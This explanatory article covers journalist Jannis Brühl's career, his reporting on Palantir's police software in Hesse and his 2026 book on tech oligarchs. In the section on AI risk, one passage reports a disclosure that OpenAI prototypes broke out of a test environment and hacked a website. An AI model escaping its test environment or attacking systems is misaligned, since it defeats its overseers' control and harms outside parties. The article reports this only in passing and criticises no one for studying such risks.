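# Jannis Brühl's reporting and views on AI and Big Tech

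## Career and reporting before ChatGPT, 2013 to 2022

Jannis Brühl is a German journalist who writes about technology companies and their effects on business, politics and private life. He heads the technology and finance reporting teams at Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a national daily newspaper in Munich. DLD's *Jannis Brühl*, a speaker profile from a Munich technology conference, describes his subjects as running "from encryption to artificial intelligence". He has written about AI and Big Tech (the largest US technology companies, such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta) for ten years, according to Medientage's *Jannis Brühl*, a speaker profile from a media-industry congress. His book *Disruption*, on the ideology of technology billionaires, came out in January 2026.

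German newspapers keep news apart from opinion. A news report sets out what happened and who says so, without the reporter's own judgement. A Kommentar is a signed opinion piece. Features fall between the two. The reporter picks the scenes and often conveys a tone, but doesn't argue for a verdict. So when Brühl quotes a politician's complaint in a feature, he doesn't necessarily agree with it. Most of his SZ articles are behind a paywall, so this account relies on signed articles that are free to read, his own report on a fellowship, conference biographies and, for the police software he covered, court documents, press reports and statements by civil-liberties groups.

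### From Süddeutsche.de to ProPublica

Brühl studied politics and American studies in Erlangen and in Portland, Oregon. By 2013 he was working mostly as an editor and economics writer for Süddeutsche.de, the online edition of the Süddeutsche Zeitung. ProPublica's *Jannis Brühl* lists the euro crisis, the arms trade and Amazon's growing market power in Germany among his topics.

That year an Arthur F. Burns fellowship, a transatlantic exchange for journalists, took him to ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom in New York funded entirely by donations. In his report on the fellowship, Brühl wrote that this funding gave reporters time, so stories ran when they were finished rather than to meet a print deadline. Some 30 journalists worked near Wall Street, spending weeks or sometimes years on one subject, mostly digging through spreadsheets and court files. Programmers who were also reporters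 built search pages for readers, including one that showed which drug companies had paid a given family doctor. Brühl wrote that this job practically did not exist in Germany. He also observed that the staff reported objectively but wanted abuses to stop, and did not aim only to inform the public in a balanced way.

Brühl's first task was to help with ProPublica's investigation of acetaminophen (paracetamol), the painkiller in Tylenol. ProPublica's *Use Only as Directed* reported that about 150 Americans a year die from accidentally taking too much of it. For comparison, Brühl gathered European poisoning figures and the rules meant to reduce them. He says this led to two tiny paragraphs in a long article and a credit for contributed research.

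That summer, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents on the agency's mass surveillance. The leaks set off a bigger debate in Germany than in the United States. Brühl had more room to write about this in *Why NSA snooping is bigger deal in Germany*, a ProPublica article in which he tried to explain the difference to American readers. He wrote it in the first person, so the judgements in it are his own. He also admits in it to using a fake name on Facebook, which he declines to reveal.

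Brühl thinks the usual explanation, the history of the Gestapo and the Stasi (the secret police of Nazi Germany and communist East Germany), is only part of the story, because the men who dominate German politics and media grew up in the democratic West and have no personal memory of either. In his view, Germans don't take individual freedoms for granted because their tradition of liberty is short, having come from the Western allies after 1945. As evidence he cites decades of domestic fights over emergency laws in the late 1960s, the "dragnet" searches of the 1970s, in which police matched personal traits across databases to look for left-wing terrorists, and the 1987 census, which many Germans boycotted. He adds two less flattering motives: the hurt of a friend who learns that he is also a target, and a mild but common hostility to America, which he calls "an ugly staple" of German politics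 on both left and right.

The history is sound, but it doesn't firmly support Brühl's explanation of the mood in 2013. Japan also got a liberal constitution under American occupation, and he doesn't test his idea on Japan or any other country with a comparable past. His forecast held up better. Chancellor Angela Merkel won that autumn's election, and Brühl had expected the affair to have little effect on it because the economy was strong and because the Social Democrats, the main opposition party, had themselves deepened intelligence cooperation with Washington after 2001.

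Brühl (2013), in *Where did Syria get its Chemical Weapons in the First Place?*, worked from documents. Syria had begun to answer questions about its stockpile under a Russian-American deal, but inspectors had no mandate to ask who had helped build it. A declassified US intelligence estimate from 1983 listed the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia as suppliers of chemical agents, delivery systems and training. Gary Crocker, a proliferation specialist at the State Department in the 1970s and 1980s, said the Soviets did the initial setup, the Syrians became proficient, and German companies came in later.

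The article, which took a few days, is most concrete about Germany's role. Between 2002 and 2006 the German government approved exports to Syria of more than 100 tons of chemicals with both civilian and military uses, including hydrogen fluoride, which can be used to make Teflon or sarin. Brühl also reports the government's statement that it had no evidence that any of the chemicals ended up in weapons. He recalls that German authorities indicted more than 150 managers over Saddam Hussein's poison-gas programme in Iraq, but only a handful went to jail. On how deeply German firms were involved in Syria, he writes that "We may never know", since the other parties in parliament had voted down a Green proposal for a fact-finding commission.

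### Palantir at the Frankfurt police

Back in Germany, Brühl made technology his main subject. At DLD he interviewed Neeraj Arora on stage. Arora, an early WhatsApp employee, thought the company had gone wrong after its sale to Facebook and was presenting a rival network. Brühl's most detailed accessible piece from these years is a feature about police software, published by Worldcrunch, a site that runs foreign journalism in English translation. The catalogue entry *German Police Using Palantir's Gotham Software*, from the London campaign group Privacy International, lists Brühl as the feature's author and gives the date as 20 November 2018.

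The subject was Hesse, the state around Frankfurt. In his NSA essay, Brühl had credited Hesse with passing Germany's first data-protection law in 1970. Since 2017, a small police team there had been testing Gotham, a program from Palantir, the Californian data-analysis company that Peter Thiel co-founded with early money from the CIA's investment arm. The Hessian version is called Hessendata. Brühl watched a chief inspector use it at police headquarters and compared what he saw with statements from Frankfurt's police president and opposition politicians, the purchase order, and testimony to a parliamentary inquiry.

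The program makes separate collections of data searchable as one. Hessendata drew on seven sources:

- three police databases of criminal cases and investigations
- records from telephone surveillance of who called whom, when and where
- the contents of selected phones that had belonged to suspects
- police telexes
- Facebook data, which US authorities obtained after a formal request for legal assistance

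An officer types a name into a search box or drags it onto a field called "Graph". Lines then appear between that person and other people, phone numbers, cars, weapons and Islamist groups. Officers had previously clicked through the databases one at a time, which took hours or days.

Besides speed, the police gave Brühl two arguments for Hessendata. In February, investigators had arrested a 17-year-old, who they said was planning an attack, after analysing Facebook chats about making bombs. Printed out, the data would have filled 14 metres of shelving. The police president, Gerhard Bereswill, also cited the 1977 kidnapping of the employers' leader Hanns Martin Schleyer by left-wing terrorists. Nobody had connected two tips about the hideout that reached different police offices, and Bereswill implied that Hessendata would have.

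Neither example supports the police's case as strongly as they wanted. Investigators got the chats from Facebook through a legal request, which they could have filed without Palantir. The software made a huge file readable, but the feature doesn't show that the arrest depended on linking that file to other data. A shared database would have brought the Schleyer tips together only if someone had entered both. Still, the hostage's murder and the two unconnected tips fairly illustrate what goes wrong when police records aren't linked.

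German law, however, deliberately keeps those records apart. Each police database has its own founding order, which specifies whose data it may hold, who may access it and how officers must handle the information. Someone entered in one file as a witness should not appear in an unrelated search. Andrej Hunko, a member of the federal parliament for the Left party, called Hessendata "de facto dragnet policing", the same 1970s method that Brühl had described to Americans five years earlier. Bereswill answered that Hesse's data-protection commissioner had approved everything and that the police soon delete data on people who are not suspects.

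Hesse's interior minister, Peter Beuth, gave Palantir the contract without inviting other bids, and the purchase order put the price at 0.01 euro. The state kept the real price secret, citing security. Beuth argued that after the attacks of 2016 the police needed better tools quickly and only Palantir had them. Four to six Palantir employees worked at the Frankfurt headquarters, accompanied by police officers. Wolfgang Greilich, a Liberal who was deputy chairman of the inquiry, asked what the contract's "no-spy clause" was worth if the company could maintain the system remotely. The technical director of the state computer centre that housed the servers told the inquiry that he couldn't completely rule out a hidden back door. Bereswill said the CIA could not get at the data.

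The article is a report, not a Kommentar (opinion piece). Brühl opens with the police, gives critics most of the second half, and passes no verdict. His wording suggests slight unease, at least in translation. He calls the search box "a kind of Robocop version of Google" and writes of a US "military-digital complex".

### The 2023 ruling and German use since

BigBrotherAwards' *Peter Beuth* (2019), the citation for a German negative prize for privacy violations, later repeated most of the objections in Brühl's feature and added that the parliamentary inquiry had never clearly settled whether the contract was lawful. It also criticized section 25a of Hesse's police law, which took effect in July 2018 and gave the software its legal basis.

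Civil-society groups challenged that section before the Federal Constitutional Court. On 16 February 2023 the court ruled it unconstitutional, along with a similar provision in Hamburg (Federal Constitutional Court, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). The Hessian provision violated the general right of personality, from which the court had derived a right to control one's own data in a 1983 census case. The court did not ban such software, and it let Hesse keep using it under conditions until a new law came into force, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest (Federal Constitutional Court, 2023). The central requirement was an "identifiable danger", according to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023). The ruling supports Hunko's complaint about legal limits more than Greilich's about Palantir's access, which is a question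 of contracts and supervision.

Hesse amended the law that year. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a survey of disputes over AI systems, records that the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a Berlin litigation group, filed a new complaint in 2024 because it thought the revised law was still inadequate. In December 2024, Hesse lifted restrictions on using AI in the analysis.

The fullest account of what has changed since Brühl's visit comes from critics at the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hackers' association. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) set out the club's objections for the new case in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*. About 200 officers had training in the program in 2018. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx now report 2,000 users and, citing press research, 15,000 uses a year. The club infers that police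 use the program for everyday work, not only for grave dangers. That is plausible, but 15,000 uses come to seven or eight per officer per year, and the total doesn't show what the cases were.

Its technical argument is stronger. The amended law sets out which kinds of police data may go into the software and requires reliable, non-discriminatory methods, but it doesn't specify how the software may link or weigh the data. Palantir's updates can change how it does so, and the logs required by the law show who opened the program but not what happened inside it. An outside review covers the software only as it was at the time. A Fraunhofer institute's 2023 review of Bavaria's version cost 430,000 euros and gave no error rates. Kurz and colleagues also cite press research that Hesse did not shrink the pool of data after the ruling. The system hides some hits from officers but still processes everything.

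Brühl ended his feature by noting that the other German states were watching Frankfurt closely. North Rhine-Westphalia began using its own version in May 2022, according to Blätter, a political monthly, and Bavaria followed in 2024. Bavarian police used theirs almost a hundred times between September 2024 and May 2025, and heise online's *Palantir* reports that some of those cases were property crimes. In Baden-Württemberg, Green party members voted overwhelmingly to cancel the state's Palantir contract immediately, but Netzpolitik, a digital-rights news site, reports that the Green state premier, Cem Özdemir, is keeping it.

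Federal interior minister Alexander Dobrindt wants Palantir's software for the federal police, according to IMI, a research group critical of the military. The domestic intelligence agency has reportedly chosen a French system instead (DW, *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (2026) explains that the choice is hard because police IT has grown piecemeal over many years and Palantir sells a ready-made solution, but a force that buys it may come to depend on the company.

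## ChatGPT, extinction warnings and the EU AI Act, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months people in the industry were warning publicly about AI. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signers of the May statement included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who both ran leading labs.

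Executives who warn that their own product might kill everyone may mean it, or they may be advertising how powerful it is. Brühl, who covered technology for the SZ throughout this debate, calls artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) "frightening" in his article *Protecting the State from Oligarchs*. He adds that powerful AI can still benefit the public, as long as companies like OpenAI, Meta and xAI don't build it secretly in "shadowy laboratories". The article is drawn from his January 2026 book, most of which he presumably wrote in 2025.

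So by then he wasn't dismissing the fear as a marketing trick. He does call it a ruse when technology billionaires promise to liberate people from society, rules and human limitations, but someone can distrust that promise and still take the warnings seriously. The evidence for his view of the fear is one sentence in an article about public administration. He doesn't mention a pause there, and the article isn't enough to establish what he thought of the two appeals in the spring of 2023.

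He also doesn't say exactly what frightens him. He may fear that people will lose control of the system, or that a few companies will keep control of it and nobody else will have a say. His proviso fits the second worry much better, because it concerns who builds the AI and how openly.

That isn't enough for someone worried about extinction. An open, public laboratory could also build something it can't control, and publishing a dangerous system would make it available to criminals too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that prototypes of its AI had broken out of a test environment and hacked a website, according to taz's *KI von OpenAI unternimmt selbstständig Hackerangriff* (2026). They would presumably have escaped from the same test environment in a publicly owned laboratory. Brühl's point about secrecy still holds, though, because the public was relying on the company to report its own failure.

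Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2024 AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models (those usable for many tasks), restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers may not cover a prototype still in the laboratory, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market.

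## The book "Disruption" and his work in 2026

Deutsche Verlags-Anstalt (DVA) published Brühl's 256-page book *Disruption* on 21 January 2026, a year and a day after Donald Trump's second inauguration. Its subtitle refers to the tech oligarchs' ideology and "the end of democracy as we know it". Brühl adapted parts of the book into *Protecting the State from Oligarchs*, the article in which he calls superintelligence frightening, for Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin. The article is mostly about what Germany should do. DVA describes the book more broadly as the story of how a few billionaires ended up beside a president, but that description is advertising copy, so the wording isn't necessarily Brühl's.

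### An avant-garde with a president

DVA describes a handful of men with billions, futuristic technology and a taste for science fiction, who feel called to shape the world to their own ideas. It names Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir; Alex Karp, who runs it; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. According to DVA, these oligarchs gained economic power first and then political power. It says they planned a "revolution from above" and have gathered around Trump since 2024 because he can put their ideas into practice.

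Brühl sees the tech oligarchs as the avant-garde of an attack on the state, using the word roughly in its military sense of the part of an army that goes ahead of the rest. He thinks they are testing, not only in the United States, whether something other than Western democracy is possible. They either build parallel structures that work faster than the state's or take government apart directly. He thinks they have allied themselves with right-wing populists to exploit the slowness of democratic procedure.

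The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) fits the second method well, though Brühl doesn't work through a case in the article. The idea was that an outsider from the technology industry could cut the American government quickly, as he might a company he had just bought. Elon Musk couldn't dismiss civil servants on his own authority, so he needed the president, and Trump set up DOGE on his first day back in office. In a review of *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* (AI and the New Fascism), a 2025 book by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, Mokre describes DOGE as an agency for smashing the welfare state.

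But Musk left at the end of May 2025, and about a week later he and Trump were fighting in public. His power over the government had depended on Trump. This weakens the case for calling the arrangement an oligarchy, since in an oligarchy the rich few rule, and Trump could evidently govern without the richest of them.

Joe Biden used the word too, warning of an emerging "oligarchy" and a "tech-industrial complex" in his farewell address on 15 January 2025. EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, takes "tech-industrial complex" to mean Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Nvidia and Tesla, and their growing influence on politics. Of DVA's four men, only Zuckerberg runs a company on that list. Two of the others come from Palantir, and the fourth runs an investment firm.

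DVA's statement that the richest people on the planet have allied themselves with the most powerful man is true of Musk and Zuckerberg but much less so of Karp or Andreessen. Those two presumably matter for their ideas and connections, which makes sense in a book about ideology. So "economic power became political power" covers at least two things: very rich men getting access to a president, and less rich men getting their theories heard.

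AI is a small part of the article, with one sentence on superintelligence near the end, after he mentions housing benefit and party donations. He calls the promise of liberation from human limits a ruse. That promise resembles transhumanism, the programme of improving human bodies and brains through technology. He doesn't use that term, but he sets humanism against the promise.

The subject was more prominent at the DLD conference in the week before the book came out. Brühl appeared there in the session "Empowering Humans in Age of AI" with Tara Chklovski of Technovation, Katja Speck of VisualVest and Saturnin Pugnet of Auspicious Fund. In announcing the session, DLD warned that the concentration of power over AI among a few thousand people is a systemic risk. The warning is the organiser's, not Brühl's, and it concerns a larger group than DVA's claim does. A few thousand people would include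 many engineers and managers at the AI companies, while DVA refers to a handful of owners and investors.

Publix also announced Brühl as a speaker at its fellowship for technology journalists in September 2026.

### Better public offices as a defence

Brühl's remedy is to make German public offices work better. He writes that the oligarchs' claims about the state are overblown and conspiratorial, but that their criticism of public administration has hit a nerve. His main example is Wohngeld Plus, a housing benefit reform that brought parts of some local administrations to a standstill, with applications taking up to 40 weeks. He adds that official language is so hard to understand that people don't file tax returns even when the state owes them a refund, and that two-thirds of Germans think the state is overburdened.

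Reporters and experts have spent years correcting disinformation, but Brühl thinks the online communities that produce it are too strong. He argues that people can get by without ever consulting a reliable source, but they still have to deal with public offices. If an office is helpful and its letters make sense, that contradicts the story of a useless state, even for people who never read a fact-check.

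This is plausible for people whose anger began with slow public services. But the article has no evidence that shorter waits reduce support for populists, and much of the radical right's campaigning, above all on immigration, has little to do with how fast a town hall pays housing benefit. Cutting rules would also have solved only part of the Wohngeld problem. The reform roughly tripled the number of households entitled to the benefit, and offices fell behind because parliament expanded it faster than towns could hire staff.

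Most of his proposals are modest. He wants civil servants with more expertise and constant feedback from citizens. He would scrap rules that nobody can justify, as long as removing them does no concrete harm. Germany already has a National Regulatory Control Council, which checks whether new laws create bureaucracy and tries to ensure that an old rule is removed for every new one, but politicians have repeatedly ignored it. Brühl hopes it will have more influence now that it belongs to the federal digital ministry, created in 2025. He would involve business, partly to avoid the conflict between companies and the state that he sees in the United States, but he wants employees and other groups represented too.

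Brühl is willing to borrow ideas from the other side. *Simple Rules for a Complex World*, by the American legal scholar Richard Epstein, is a standard work among libertarians, who want as little state as possible, but Brühl suggests rereading it as a case for a state that is "strong, but uncomplicated". He would also take "user orientation over pure legal certainty" from the technology that made the oligarchs rich.

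That last idea is the riskiest on his list, and his own reporting from Frankfurt shows why. Palantir's program was convenient for the police because it joined databases that lawmakers had deliberately kept separate, so an official who put the user first would have bought it. Brühl's condition about concrete harm might have stopped the purchase, but it is hard to show concrete harm from linking police files before it happens.

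He also tells anyone who wants to disrupt bureaucracy that the only alternative to a law-abiding, sometimes inefficient administration is the rule of a "father" or patron. The English text ends that thought with "one sole authority", but his German sentence ends with *des Führers*, "of the leader", which no German reader would take as neutral.

"Only" seems too strong. Mokre summarises another possibility that Mühlhoff describes. When an official withdraws someone's unemployment benefit, the decision rests on legal entitlements, and the person can contest it. An algorithm instead uses probabilities based on how others in the same group have behaved. Mühlhoff calls this a shift from deciding a case to betting on it. Such a system is neither a law-bound bureaucracy nor a patron, although whoever designs it has some of a patron's power. An office with a 40-week backlog would be tempted to buy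 such a system, and it might well score high on user orientation.

Brühl also wants a cap on political donations. He concedes that donations haven't yet decided German elections, but he worries that money from the technology industry, or from individuals such as Musk, could flood in. He points out that wealthy people from other EU countries can give without limit. A cap would restrict those donors but do less about Musk, because German law already stops parties from accepting more than 1,000 euros from a foreigner outside the EU. Musk's main intervention in the 2025 German election was a long public conversation with Alice Weidel, the leader of the far-right AfD, on X, which he owns. A donation cap might not affect that kind of intervention at all.

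### Digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or region to run its essential technology without depending on foreign companies. DVA advertises *Disruption* as an explanation of why this ability matters so much, and promises that Brühl will show how Europe can build resilience. The bookseller's page quotes one line of praise from an unnamed reviewer, who calls the book instructive and the best argument for finally moving faster on digital sovereignty, which everyone is already talking about.

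People who talk about digital sovereignty don't all want the same thing. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, wants Germany and the EU to be "players" in the market instead of customers. In Reuters' *EU need for 'digital sovereignty' does not mean protectionism, German minister says* (2025), he argues for European infrastructure that reduces dependence on American providers without abandoning them completely. He also talks about a huge growth market. This is largely industrial policy, and a minister could call it a success if German software companies grew.

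Brühl has nothing against German and European companies making a profit, as long as it is a by-product of solutions that serve citizens and democracy. He warns that resisting the excessive influence of American companies must not become an opportunity for German ones to lobby.

He has good reason to be wary because, as he writes in his passage on donations, the EU has plenty of very rich entrepreneurs who want to support the radical right's agenda. If one of them owned the cloud service that German ministries use, Germany would rely less on America but would still depend on a billionaire. A European supplier does solve some problems, since it is subject to European courts and a US president can't order it to cut off service. But to protect itself against an owner with political ambitions, a ministry needs other safeguards, such as the right to end the contract and take its data with it.

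Brühl complains that Germany's federal states often develop separate software for the same function, and he hopes this will soon end. When the sixteen states buy separately, a European newcomer faces sixteen small customers with different requirements. An established American company can handle this much more easily because it already has a finished product. If the states agreed on common requirements, they might strengthen digital sovereignty.

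### Why the billionaires moved right

DVA says that Brühl explains the American tech elite's swing to the right, and its summary treats ideas and planning as central. Other writers have attributed the same men's shift to other causes. They are not writing about Brühl's book, but their explanations are a fair test of the thesis as DVA presents it.

Adrian Daub, a professor at Stanford, agrees that the group is small. In Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), a podcast interview about his book *What Tech Calls Governing*, he says that a small class of billionaires, including Andreessen, Musk and Thiel, became radical in a backlash, but that the technology world as a whole has not changed its politics. In his view, these billionaires resented the social pressures that followed the pandemic and efforts to hold them to account, such as the MeToo movement against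 sexual harassment. According to Stanford University's *New book takes on the dominance of Silicon Valley billionaires*, Daub also links their drive for dominance to fragile masculinity, and follows it from their families into gyms, universities and courtrooms.

On this account, men who were already angry at their critics looked for an ideology to justify not having to answer to anyone.

Andreessen's account partly supports Daub. He has described a "Deal" under which technology founders backed Democrats and donated to good causes, and the public admired them in return. TNI's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* quotes him on why it broke down: "What changed basically was the kids." He says graduates of top universities had become radical after the financial crisis and probably the Iraq war, and by 2013 were arriving with the belief that capitalism and technology were evil. TNI, a left-wing research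 institute in Amsterdam, calls his description of the Deal cartoonish.

He sounds aggrieved, as Daub would expect, but his grievance began years before MeToo and the pandemic. His story is also flattering for an investor to tell, because it doesn't mention money.

Timing is a problem for most of these explanations. Thiel supported Trump in 2016, before MeToo became a mass movement in late 2017 and well before the pandemic, so the backlash Daub describes can't explain his initial support. DVA dates the start of the oligarchy around Trump to 2024. An explanation that fits Thiel may therefore not fit Zuckerberg, and vice versa.

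Kremers (2026) attacks explanations from ideology more directly in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, an article in the German edition of the socialist magazine Jacobin. Mühlhoff argues that a set of beliefs, including transhumanism and longtermism, links the AI companies to Trump. Longtermism gives great moral weight to the many people who might live in the far future. Kremers objects that Mühlhoff lumps cyberlibertarianism together with neoreaction, and that this doesn't explain why the tech elite is really moving right. Cyberlibertarians want the state to leave the internet and its users alone, while neoreactionaries want to replace democracy with a state that a chief executive runs like a company, in which most people are customers without a vote.

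The same objection applies at least partly to Brühl. In his Publix article he writes of a "libertarian-authoritarian attack on the state", a phrase that combines two seemingly opposite ideas. Cyberlibertarian ideas were already common in Silicon Valley in the 1990s, and many of the people who held them voted for Democrats for a long time afterwards. Since those ideas stayed the same, they can't by themselves explain a later political change.

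SWP (2025), a Berlin institute that advises the German government and parliament on foreign policy, argues that what these entrepreneurs present as libertarian thinking is ultimately only a striving for unrestricted power. Their rejection of regulation and their low regard for elections both fit that argument. On this reading, a man can be libertarian about the rules that bind him and authoritarian about everyone else without contradiction, which is a decent defence of the hyphen in Brühl's phrase. But SWP's account has the same problem with dates, since rich founders presumably liked power in 2012 as well.

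Economic interests explain the timing better. Mokre, who works for the Vienna Chamber of Labour, criticises Mühlhoff for defining fascism without reference to these interests. Mokre notes that Trump's first presidency relied mainly on fossil-fuel and property companies. This time, the billionaires behind Facebook, Instagram, X and now TikTok are his allies. They are also large investors in AI companies and profit directly from billions in American government support. Mokre adds that true believers in the set of ideas Mühlhoff describes play only marginal roles in the technology scene and the Trump government.

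The AI boom made these companies need things that a government can speed up or block, such as power plants, building permits and chip exports. That gives someone like Zuckerberg a reason to befriend a president in 2024 that he didn't have in 2016. It doesn't explain Thiel, who had chosen his side long before. The few who came early were probably driven mainly by ideas, and "avant-garde" suits them quite well. Most of the many who came later, probably mainly for business reasons, look more like followers.

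If the latecomers shifted for business reasons, they could shift back under another president, and DVA's talk of a planned revolution overstates what they are doing. Brühl's proposals don't depend on why these men shifted. A housing office that answers in four weeks takes an argument away from populists, whatever their wealthy allies believe. But if Daub is right that these men are trying to escape accountability, then competition authorities, labour courts and harassment law matter at least as much as better forms, and Brühl's article on defending the state doesn't mention them.
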